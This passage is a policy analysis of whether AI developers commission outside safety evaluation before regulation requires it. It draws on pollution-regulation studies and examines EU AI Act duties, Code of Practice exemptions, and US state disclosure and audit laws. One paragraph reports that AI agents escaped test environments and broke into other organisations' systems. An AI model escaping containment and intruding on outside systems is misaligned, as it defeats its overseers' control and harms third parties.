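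For eight years, then, these companies faced a specific draft rule that never came to bind them. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, followed 199 of their plants through this period. Average air emissions fell by 49%, from 7,719 pounds a year in 1995 to 3,924 in 2003. (The rule concerned water, but the same solvents and metals produce both kinds of pollution, and most of the plants reported no releases to surface water at all.)

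The industry and the EPA also ran a voluntary scheme, the Strategic Goals Program, from the end of 1997 to 2002, and 65 of the plants joined it. Over the whole period, members cut their emissions no more than comparable plants outside the program did. The members' average emissions fell by only 7%, although these plants were much cleaner to start with.

Brouhle and colleagues attribute more of the change to the threat of the rule. They found that plants that shifted their emissions further away from the chemicals covered by the proposals also cut their total emissions by more. The relationship was strong in every version of the analysis and held both after the first proposal and as the stricter one approached.

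This evidence is weaker than it looks because the measure of the threat is partly a measure of the result. If a plant emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, halving the covered chemicals for any reason lowers their share of emissions from 50% to 33% and cuts total emissions by 25%. That would appear in the data as a response to the threat even if the owner had never heard of the proposal. The result does imply that the big cuts tended to be in covered chemicals. Fear of the rule would produce that pattern, but so would cheap substitutes for those chemicals.

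Up to 2000, plants likely to join the voluntary scheme cut their emissions by less than other plants did. After that, with the stricter proposal pending, they cut by more. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that the industry may have needed to convince the EPA that the scheme worked. If so, companies joined while the threat was mild and left the expensive cuts until it became serious. Brouhle and colleagues also review studies of two federal climate programmes, where Congress was not close to passing a law. Participants in one did no better than outsiders and possibly worse, and in the other the savings faded after the first years.

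The emissions data stop in 2003, the year of the exemption, so they cannot show whether metal finishers relaxed their efforts once the threat had gone. That would have been the best test of whether the threat had mattered.

### European websites at the GDPR deadline

The timing is much clearer for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 25, 2018. Regulators could impose large fines from that day. Every company with a website in Europe had two years' notice of the final text and the date it would apply.

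For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Martin Degeling and colleagues repeatedly visited the most popular websites in each of the EU's 28 member states, 6,579 in all, starting months before the deadline for complying with the General Data Protection Regulation. They recorded which sites had a privacy policy, when its text changed, and whether the site asked visitors for consent to cookies (small files used to track them).

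Sites had two years' warning but left much of the work to the last few months. Most already had a privacy policy, and 84.5% had one by the deadline. Of the sites with an existing policy, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline. The share showing a cookie notice rose by 16 percentage points between January and the end of May, to 62.1%.

A simple calculation of costs predicts this, since a new privacy policy costs no more to write late than early and is of little use before the law applies. The crawl could not detect the slower work behind a new policy, such as finding out what personal data a company holds, which firms may well have begun in 2016. It also began too late to detect policies rewritten in the first year.

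System cards could therefore mislead readers about when AI developers began to prepare. A developer might spend a year building secure access for outside testers and publish nothing about it until its first model release after the deadline. Changes in outside testing could also cluster around either the date the AI Act's duties become binding or the date enforcement begins. If testing jumped only when enforcement began, fear of penalties would be a better explanation than respect for the law.

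### What early movers got in return

Companies that joined the 33/50 programme seem to have received gentler treatment, even though the EPA had promised that joining would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam compared inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act at 1,257 plants. By 1995, membership had reduced the likelihood of an enforcement action by about 44% and inspections by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model. Companies that had faced an enforcement action in the two years before the programme, and so had the most to gain from gentler treatment, were 12 percentage points more likely to join.

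None of this changed the rules. This influence is more modest than the kind Lutz and Denicolò model, and perhaps more common, because a friendly inspector can grant it without a legislature's approval. An AI developer that invites outsiders in early might similarly hope that a regulator will believe its account when something goes wrong.

DuPont is usually cited as a company that helped to change the rule itself, because it offered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited them. Its longer history fits the idea that expected regulation drives investment. DuPont began looking for substitutes in the 1970s, when scientists first warned about the ozone layer and the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs. It largely gave up the search around 1981, when further American rules no longer seemed likely,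 and resumed it in 1986 as treaty talks advanced. That September, it publicly supported an international limit.

People still disagree about why DuPont came to support ending CFC production. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont would earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, but that customers would pay for the substitutes only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. DuPont itself cited the science. It had promised in the 1970s to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful, and it said it had kept that promise.

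The dates in March 1988 favour DuPont's account of the final step. On March 4, its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected in writing a request from three senators to stop production, saying the evidence did not justify it. On March 15, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced its phase-out nine days later. DuPont probably would not have refused the senators' request if it had been carrying out a long-planned strategy.

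But this does not explain why DuPont supported a limit on CFCs in 1986, before that evidence existed. A limit would also have been good for its business, because scarcity raises the price of what producers may still sell. DuPont probably wanted moderate regulation for business reasons and accepted a complete ban because of the science. If so, its early support may have helped secure a treaty, while the later tightening owed more to the evidence that had also persuaded DuPont.

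### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law?

All the studies so far have to estimate what companies would have done otherwise. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz avoided this problem in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) by running experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to read different accounts of what companies were doing voluntarily about an environmental problem, then measured how much those people wanted the government to regulate. Because the assignment was random, differences in the answers must come from the accounts.

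The experiments involved voters, environmental activists and government officials, the three groups a company would need to satisfy to avoid a law. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

These experiments directly support the mechanism that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett proposed. The result is rather uncomfortable because the programmes did not have to be as good as the law they displaced. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted. In real life, activists who campaign for a law for a living may be harder to dissuade, and voters will also hear from the other side.

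These results suggest that outside testing of AI models will reduce the demand for law less than an industry-wide effort would, because it has never involved the whole industry. A developer that hoped to head off legislation would need its rivals to invite testers too, which gives it a self-interested reason to support industry-wide commitments.

### From factories to AI developers

Innes and Sam compared 319 companies. A study of frontier developers can compare only about half a dozen, so if one of them changes its testing because it has hired a new head of safety, the industry average moves by about a sixth of that company's change. No statistical correction can make up for such a small sample. Dated documents like Heckert's letter are more useful here than regressions, because they can show what a company was refusing to do shortly before it did it.

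The pollution studies also measured something stable, since a pound of toluene released in 1995 is the same as a pound released in 1988. Outside tests of a 2024 model and a 2026 model may have little in common, because the later model can do things that nobody would have thought to test for in the earlier one. A developer could therefore hire more evaluators every year and still leave a growing share of its models' abilities unexamined.

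Vidovic and Khanna relied on the Toxics Release Inventory because companies have to report to it. They cite Kim and Lyon, who found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased in the companies' favour. Until 2026, nearly everything the public knew about outside testing at frontier AI developers came from voluntary reports.

Early compliance is also hard to define. Degeling and colleagues could check whether a website had a privacy policy, even if they could not judge its quality. No comparable check exists for an outside evaluation, because nobody has agreed how long testers need, how much access they should have, or which findings should delay a release. If a developer tests before a law takes effect, it is often a matter of opinion whether that testing would have satisfied the law.

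These differences probably give AI developers more influence than the factories had. The EPA could work out for itself that its rule would close half of the metal-finishing shops. An official writing rules for outside evaluation has to ask the developers what the effects would be, and only those that have already run such tests can answer.

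## What the EU rules require of independent evaluation

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but its wording lets them use their own staff. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also promise to bring in outside evaluators before a major release, unless they qualify for one of two exemptions. For both exemptions, the developer is the first to judge whether it qualifies.

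### The Act does not choose the tester

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

*Article 55*, reproduced online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets out four duties for developers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. The article does not specify who should carry out the evaluation.

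Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties by themselves. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice between the two open. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* made much the same point when the first draft of the Code went beyond the Act.

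Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, takes a stricter view. In November 2026 she told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers to use external experts when a model is very capable, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The best argument for her reading is probably that if the leading companies all use outside evaluators, a purely internal evaluation may no longer be state of the art or, for the riskiest models, "appropriate". But a court would still have to explain why the "or" doesn't permit internal evaluation alone, and she may have been describing the Code loosely. A developer that tests only internally therefore has the better textual argument, but the enforcer seems to disagree.

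### What a signatory promises

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to having outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. Hiring outside cybersecurity specialists therefore does not cover biological weapons. Every signatory must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

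The matching reporting rule is looser. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In that report, they have to justify the lack of outside evaluators only if none took part. If the rule is read literally, a developer could use outside evaluators for one risk, fail to find any for the other three, and not have to explain why.

An evaluator counts as independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Charging the developer a fee probably does not disqualify an evaluator, since it can do so without depending on the developer. But the Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer, so it is unclear whether a small evaluator with one big client would qualify.

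The Commission has more specific criteria for the experts it appoints to evaluate models on its behalf. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically rule an expert out, but an evaluator that has recently worked for a developer may find it harder to work for the Commission, which matters if evaluators are scarce.

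Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models, and secure systems for handling information. They must agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see.

The duty to obtain outside evaluation arises during a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it places a model on the EU market. Signatories also run lighter tests during development, which they can do alone. A company could therefore use a model internally for months before any outsider sees it. For its most capable models on sale, a signatory must normally update its report every six months based on a full assessment, and outside evaluation may then be required again.

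Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, they should see the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and some of its internal workings. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals may hide what a model is able to do. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. Some tests have been much shorter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the Act's duties had begun to apply.

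The developer decides whether to release the model, and evaluators cannot veto that decision. The developer must then tell the AI Office whether and how their input affected it. The developer must also give the Office any reports the evaluators have made available, subject to confidentiality agreements, though the public may never see those reports.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. In this respect, outsiders who test a model after its release have stronger rights than those who test it before.

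### Two ways to do without an outside evaluator

A signatory does not need an outside evaluator if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing "safe reference model". The reference model must have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for the signatory's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

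The new model then has to satisfy three conditions for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

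The developer must leave a margin for errors in these comparisons and justify its conclusion to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

The rules for older models are lenient. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already on sale when the Code came out, so they can serve as reference models even if no outsider tested them for every risk. This helps more with the smaller, cheaper models that companies release alongside their flagships than with the flagships themselves, which now score far higher.

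Small changes can also add up across upgrades, because an upgrade that has passed its own assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. If five upgrades in a row each raised a score by 2 points, and the developer treated every rise as minor, the last would score 10 points above the model that outsiders had tested. A developer can't claim the exemption if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown materially, but the comparison is always with the reference model, which the developer chooses.

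The other exemption is for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and fail to appoint one. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They may then go ahead without an outside test, but must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much to allow. It is also unclear whether a developer has "failed" if evaluators turned it down because the fee was too low or the access too limited. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which would count against a sham search.

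In the cost calculation for a single developer, an easy exemption removed the incentive to prepare. The requirement to search early for evaluators limits this problem, because a developer that starts looking two weeks before release shouldn't qualify for the exemption. A call for evaluators lasting 20 working days, followed by 20 working days of testing, takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations.

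### A modest upgrade

Suppose a developer released model A in January after outside evaluators had tested it for all four risks. In June, it wants to release A.1, a version with extra training in programming. Does the developer need an outside evaluator again?

It first has to ask whether the extra training materially undermines its earlier reasons for judging A's risks acceptable. If not, it can release A.1 after lighter tests of its own. If so, it must finish a full assessment before the release, and that brings back the duty to use outsiders. (If A.1 counts as a separate model, the full assessment is compulsory anyway.)

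The developer can still claim the exemption for similarly safe models, one risk at a time. Imagine the following benchmark scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Benchmark | A | A.1 | Outside evaluator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70 | 71 | No risk of its own, but affects every comparison |
| Biological and similar weapons | 35 | 35 | No |
| Loss of control | 20 | 20 | No |
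| Manipulation | 50 | 50 | No |
| Cyberattack | 40 | 52 | Yes |

If the other conditions hold, the developer needs an outside evaluator only for cyberattacks. If general ability had risen from 70 to 80, the exemption would be doubtful for all four risks, because the comparison includes general ability as well as the specific dangers. Even then, the developer could reuse any parts of the January assessment that were still appropriate and ask outsiders to focus on what had changed.

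A truly modest upgrade usually needs no outside evaluator, but an upgrade that looks modest to customers may still need one. In this example, a developer that starts looking for an evaluator in June will probably miss its release date, while one that has kept a cybersecurity evaluator on contract since January may still meet it. The AI Office does not approve the decision in advance. It receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the developer supplies an interim version first.

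### How much access is appropriate

The Code often uses "appropriate" where an evaluator or developer would want a number. Under its glossary, a measure can be appropriate by following best practice, matching the state of the art, or using more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues tried to turn these three terms into levels of access for outside evaluators. They reviewed the literature, existing standards and published evaluation reports, and consulted experts.

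| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
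| AL3 | Examine the internals fully and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | More innovative |

Deeper access should help evaluators find dangerous abilities that prompts alone would miss. It can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators with more time and information can repeat tests and correct their mistakes. However, word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and the developer's staff have to supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these problems with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other safeguards familiar from older industries, but they concede that some of the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for routine large-scale use.

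The levels give evaluators and developers a common vocabulary, but the link to the Code is the paper's own non-binding interpretation. The glossary joins its three terms with "or" and does not tie them to the size of a capability jump, so a developer could argue that AL1 is always enough. The chapter's opening principles weaken that argument, because in them signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, AL2 is closer to the normal standard for a new flagship model, and AL1 is for cases where little is at stake.

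The glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of these models themselves accept as the best way to assess risk, so the process Edelman described could fix that standard at a low level of access for outside evaluators. A developer that gives outsiders deep access early makes this less likely, whether or not it intends to.

### What a developer that does not sign must show

Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only following such a standard, which is a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission would then have to treat them as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless there was evidence to the contrary. Relying on the Code is weaker than having this presumption, but it gives signatories a known list of things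 to show.

A developer that neither signs the code of practice nor follows a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not list acceptable alternatives. The developer could offer thorough internal tests by a team separate from the one that built the model, and cite recital 114 to explain why it used no outsiders. The Commission could still find those tests inadequate.

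In practice, the Code may already be the standard for all developers, including those that haven't signed it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If he is right, a developer that doesn't sign still has to match the Code's substance. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers in Europe, so he knows how the AI Office has dealt with them, but his compliance work also gives him some reason to stress how much the regulator expects.

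### From binding duties to requests for information

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches for the first year. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would spend that year helping developers comply, particularly those that followed the Code. Like members of the 33/50 programme, signatories could hope for friendlier treatment.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned. The EU postponed other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software to December 2027 and later.

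The implementing regulation that the Commission adopted that July lets it demand access, for its own evaluations, to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. This access can exceed what the developer's employees have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and the regulation does not exclude breaches from the first year. A developer that ignored its duties until August 2026 therefore took some risk, although nobody has tested whether the Commission could fine it for that year.

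The Commission first used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29 and Mätzler to August 24. It is not clear which date is right. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of Saturday, August 29, so Mondaq could have mistaken the date of her announcement for the date of the requests.

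It is also not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, so developers had good reason to treat the requests as binding despite the title.

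Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the answers. The Commission has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer relied on an exemption. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure environments in which to test models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

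On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. That summer, agents built on the two companies' models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She described requests for information as the usual first step and said investigations could follow. She did not announce any fine or formal proceedings.

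It isn't certain that the Act covers these incidents, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act's wording could support either side. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Under the narrower reading, the Act would do little to regulate an unreleased model that escapes during a test. The Code's outside evaluators might not have prevented such an escape either, since they only have to start work before the model goes on the market.

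### When outside evaluation still counts as early

These dates affect how to interpret a rise in outside testing. Any effect of EU law on the December 2024 tests of o1 came from anticipating duties that did not yet apply. For tests from August 2025 onward, the interpretation could depend on who commissioned them.

| Period | Outside evaluation of a new model by a signatory | Outside evaluation of a new model by a non-signatory |
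|---|---|---|
| Before August 2, 2025 | Anticipatory | Anticipatory |
| August 2, 2025 to August 1, 2026 | Keeps a promise that already applies, before any penalty is possible | Exceeds the Act's wording; may anticipate what the Commission will accept |
| From August 2, 2026 | Ordinary compliance | Still exceeds the wording, but helps to answer a regulator that is now asking |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so any outside testing done on them before then to meet the Act is early preparation. A developer could also be preparing for a harmonised standard, which might make outside evaluation part of how a developer obtains a presumption of conformity.

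When signatories ran tests in the year to August 2026, they had already promised to use outside evaluators and were relying on that promise to show compliance with a law in force. These tests can be misread as voluntary early action because they came before enforcement began.

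## What California, New York and Illinois require

The American state laws mostly require developers to disclose outside evaluation, not to obtain it. A developer can meet a disclosure duty by reporting that no outside evaluation took place. In California, a developer that tests a new model without outsiders has to disclose this but usually has to do nothing more. Under the EU Code, a signatory that does the same has to justify it to a regulator. Illinois is the only state that will require developers to hire an outsider, and only to audit the company.

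### What SB 53 makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to address outside evaluation in two documents. Section 22757.12(a) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. Section 22757.12(c) requires a report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer's report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved."

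The Act does not define "third-party evaluator" or "involved", so the terms would cover a government institute with a month of access and might also cover a consultant who spent an afternoon writing prompts. The developer doesn't have to name the evaluators or reveal how much time they had. It must summarise the results of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, so outsiders' findings should appear if they formed part of those assessments. The EU Code requires far more detail, but the developer reports it to the AI Office, not to the public.

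California also defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The list does not include harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must examine.

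Only developers with revenue above $500 million have to report on outside evaluators. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

### Is "not at all" a lawful answer?

If a large developer releases a model that no outsider has tested and reports that no third-party evaluators were involved, it almost certainly satisfies the reporting duty, because the Act sets no minimum extent of involvement. The same section encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. In its findings, the legislature gives transparency as the Act's purpose and accepts that safety will partly depend on developers taking due care.

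The framework duty is harder to satisfy in this way. A developer that must describe how it approaches "using third parties" arguably has to use some. The same list includes responding to safety incidents, and a framework that said the developer would ignore them could hardly meet the Act's definition of a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Courts must also interpret the Act liberally in light of its purposes.

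But a developer that assesses its models thoroughly with its own staff does have such protocols, and it can describe its reliance on internal teams as its approach. Legislators also considered compulsory audits and left them out of the final law. A year later, the governor was still asking experts whether California should require outside verification, which suggests that SB 53 doesn't already require it. Answering "not at all" therefore probably satisfies both duties, provided it is true and the developer hasn't promised otherwise in its framework.

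Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further, arguing that a company could comply while declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The group was campaigning against SB 53 as a national standard, so it had reason to interpret the law as requiring as little as possible. Its reading is probably too pessimistic for the framework duty as a whole, but it seems about right for outside evaluation.

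### False statements and broken promises

Under section 22757.15 of California's law, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

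Under the Act, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about its testing violates the Act but cannot be fined under it.

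The good-faith defence covers a developer's statements but not its conduct. If a developer's framework promises outside testing for biological weapons risks before every major release, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken its framework even if it acted in good faith. If its report then claims that the test took place, it has probably committed another violation. A rival whose framework promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate" could skip the same test, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove a breach. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary promises legally enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

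Under SB 53, a developer can also withdraw a promise by revising its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law means a developer could drop its commitment to outside testing, release a model the next week and publish the new framework after that, although its report on the model would still have to be accurate. In the theory of how firms head off legislation, a promise deters legislators only if it is hard to take back, but a promise under SB 53 is fairly easy to withdraw, even though breaking it is risky.

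California's fine is small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue above which a developer counts as large, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California's fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to spend much on outside evaluators, but the bad publicity of a lawsuit from the Attorney General might.

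### When a system card is the legal report

Under section 22757.12(c)(3), a developer complies if it includes the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". OpenAI's system card for o1, published about a year before SB 53 began to apply, would have met the law's requirements on outside evaluation with little or no change.

This is good evidence of codification, but the legislature codified only the document. Outside testing stayed voluntary, although a reader of a 2026 system card that describes outside tests could think the law required them.

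In its findings, the legislature raised the concern that "not all developers" report consistently or fully enough. A rule like this costs more for a company that has published little than for one with detailed system cards, as in Denicolò's model of a leader that gains from regulation. But writing a few extra paragraphs costs too little to give anyone much of an advantage. Readers benefit most, because they can now expect a statement about outside evaluators from companies that used to leave the subject out.

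### New York copies the disclosures, Illinois adds an audit

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation described New York's RAISE Act as the stronger model because the bill legislators had passed required reasonable safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended act largely follows SB 53, including on outside evaluators. A developer that spent the autumn of 2025 preparing for the original bill was therefore preparing for stricter requirements than New York enacted.

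Illinois requires the same disclosures. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a large developer's framework must address third-party evaluations as well as risk assessment, safeguards and internal use. SB 315 also requires an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins describes as the first such requirement in the country.

The auditor must have suitable experience and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, and send them to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

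The audit's effect on outside evaluation will depend on what the developer promises in its framework. If the developer promises that outsiders will test every major model, the auditor should notice when they haven't, but if it promises no outside testing, the auditor will have no breach to find.

Even so, the audit partly addresses a complaint about SB 53 from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said that without outside verification, officials would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In Illinois, an auditor, and not just the Attorney General, will look for broken promises. That should make developers keep their promises, though it may also discourage them from making specific ones.

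Davis Wright Tremaine argue that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will use and sell the same models across the country. The argument is persuasive for disclosures, which are similar in all three states. A national standard for audits would depend on Illinois alone, at least until other states act. According to DLA Piper, Virginia has so far only told its officials to study whether independent verification organisations would work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers can also satisfy the Illinois duty by complying with federal requirements, including on audits, that state officials must identify as at least as strict as their own.

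| Law | Must developers disclose their use of outside evaluators? | Must they obtain an outside evaluation or audit? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (Business and Professions Code, sections 22757.12 and 22757.15) | Yes, since January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended in March 2026) | Yes, from January 2027 | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
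| SB 315, Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Yes; framework duties start in January 2028 | Annual audit of the company from January 2028; no evaluation of the model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| SB 813, California (Chapter 179, Statutes of 2026; section 8898.4) | No | No, and the law states this expressly | Assessors can lose their designation |
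| AB 1405, California (Chapter 178, Statutes of 2026) | No | No | Auditors can lose their registration |

### Assessors that nobody has to hire

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate the people who assess AI companies. *SB 813* (2026, text reproduced by CalMatters) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. Under section 8898.4, no company has to use one to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. In a press release, the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

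A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a normal market fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. It must also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. The drafters may have borrowed this wording from the EU Code's definition of an independent evaluator, which is very similar. The Code also rules out financial dependence, which California instead addresses through the fee rule and a requirement that financial relationships not affect the organisation's judgment.

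Developers gain little legal protection from using these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, giving them a much stronger reason to seek an assessment early. Developers can formally influence the standards, because the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, alongside safety experts.

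CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from accepting one for 12 months after the audit.

The ban on unregistered auditors may not cover many of the people who test models. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Apollo's test of o1 measured what the model would do under pressure, so it probably wouldn't count as a covered audit if AB 1405 uses the same definition. In that case, an unregistered laboratory could keep running such tests after 2029. An audit of a company's compliance with SB 53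 would fall under the registration rules, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to commission one.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services.

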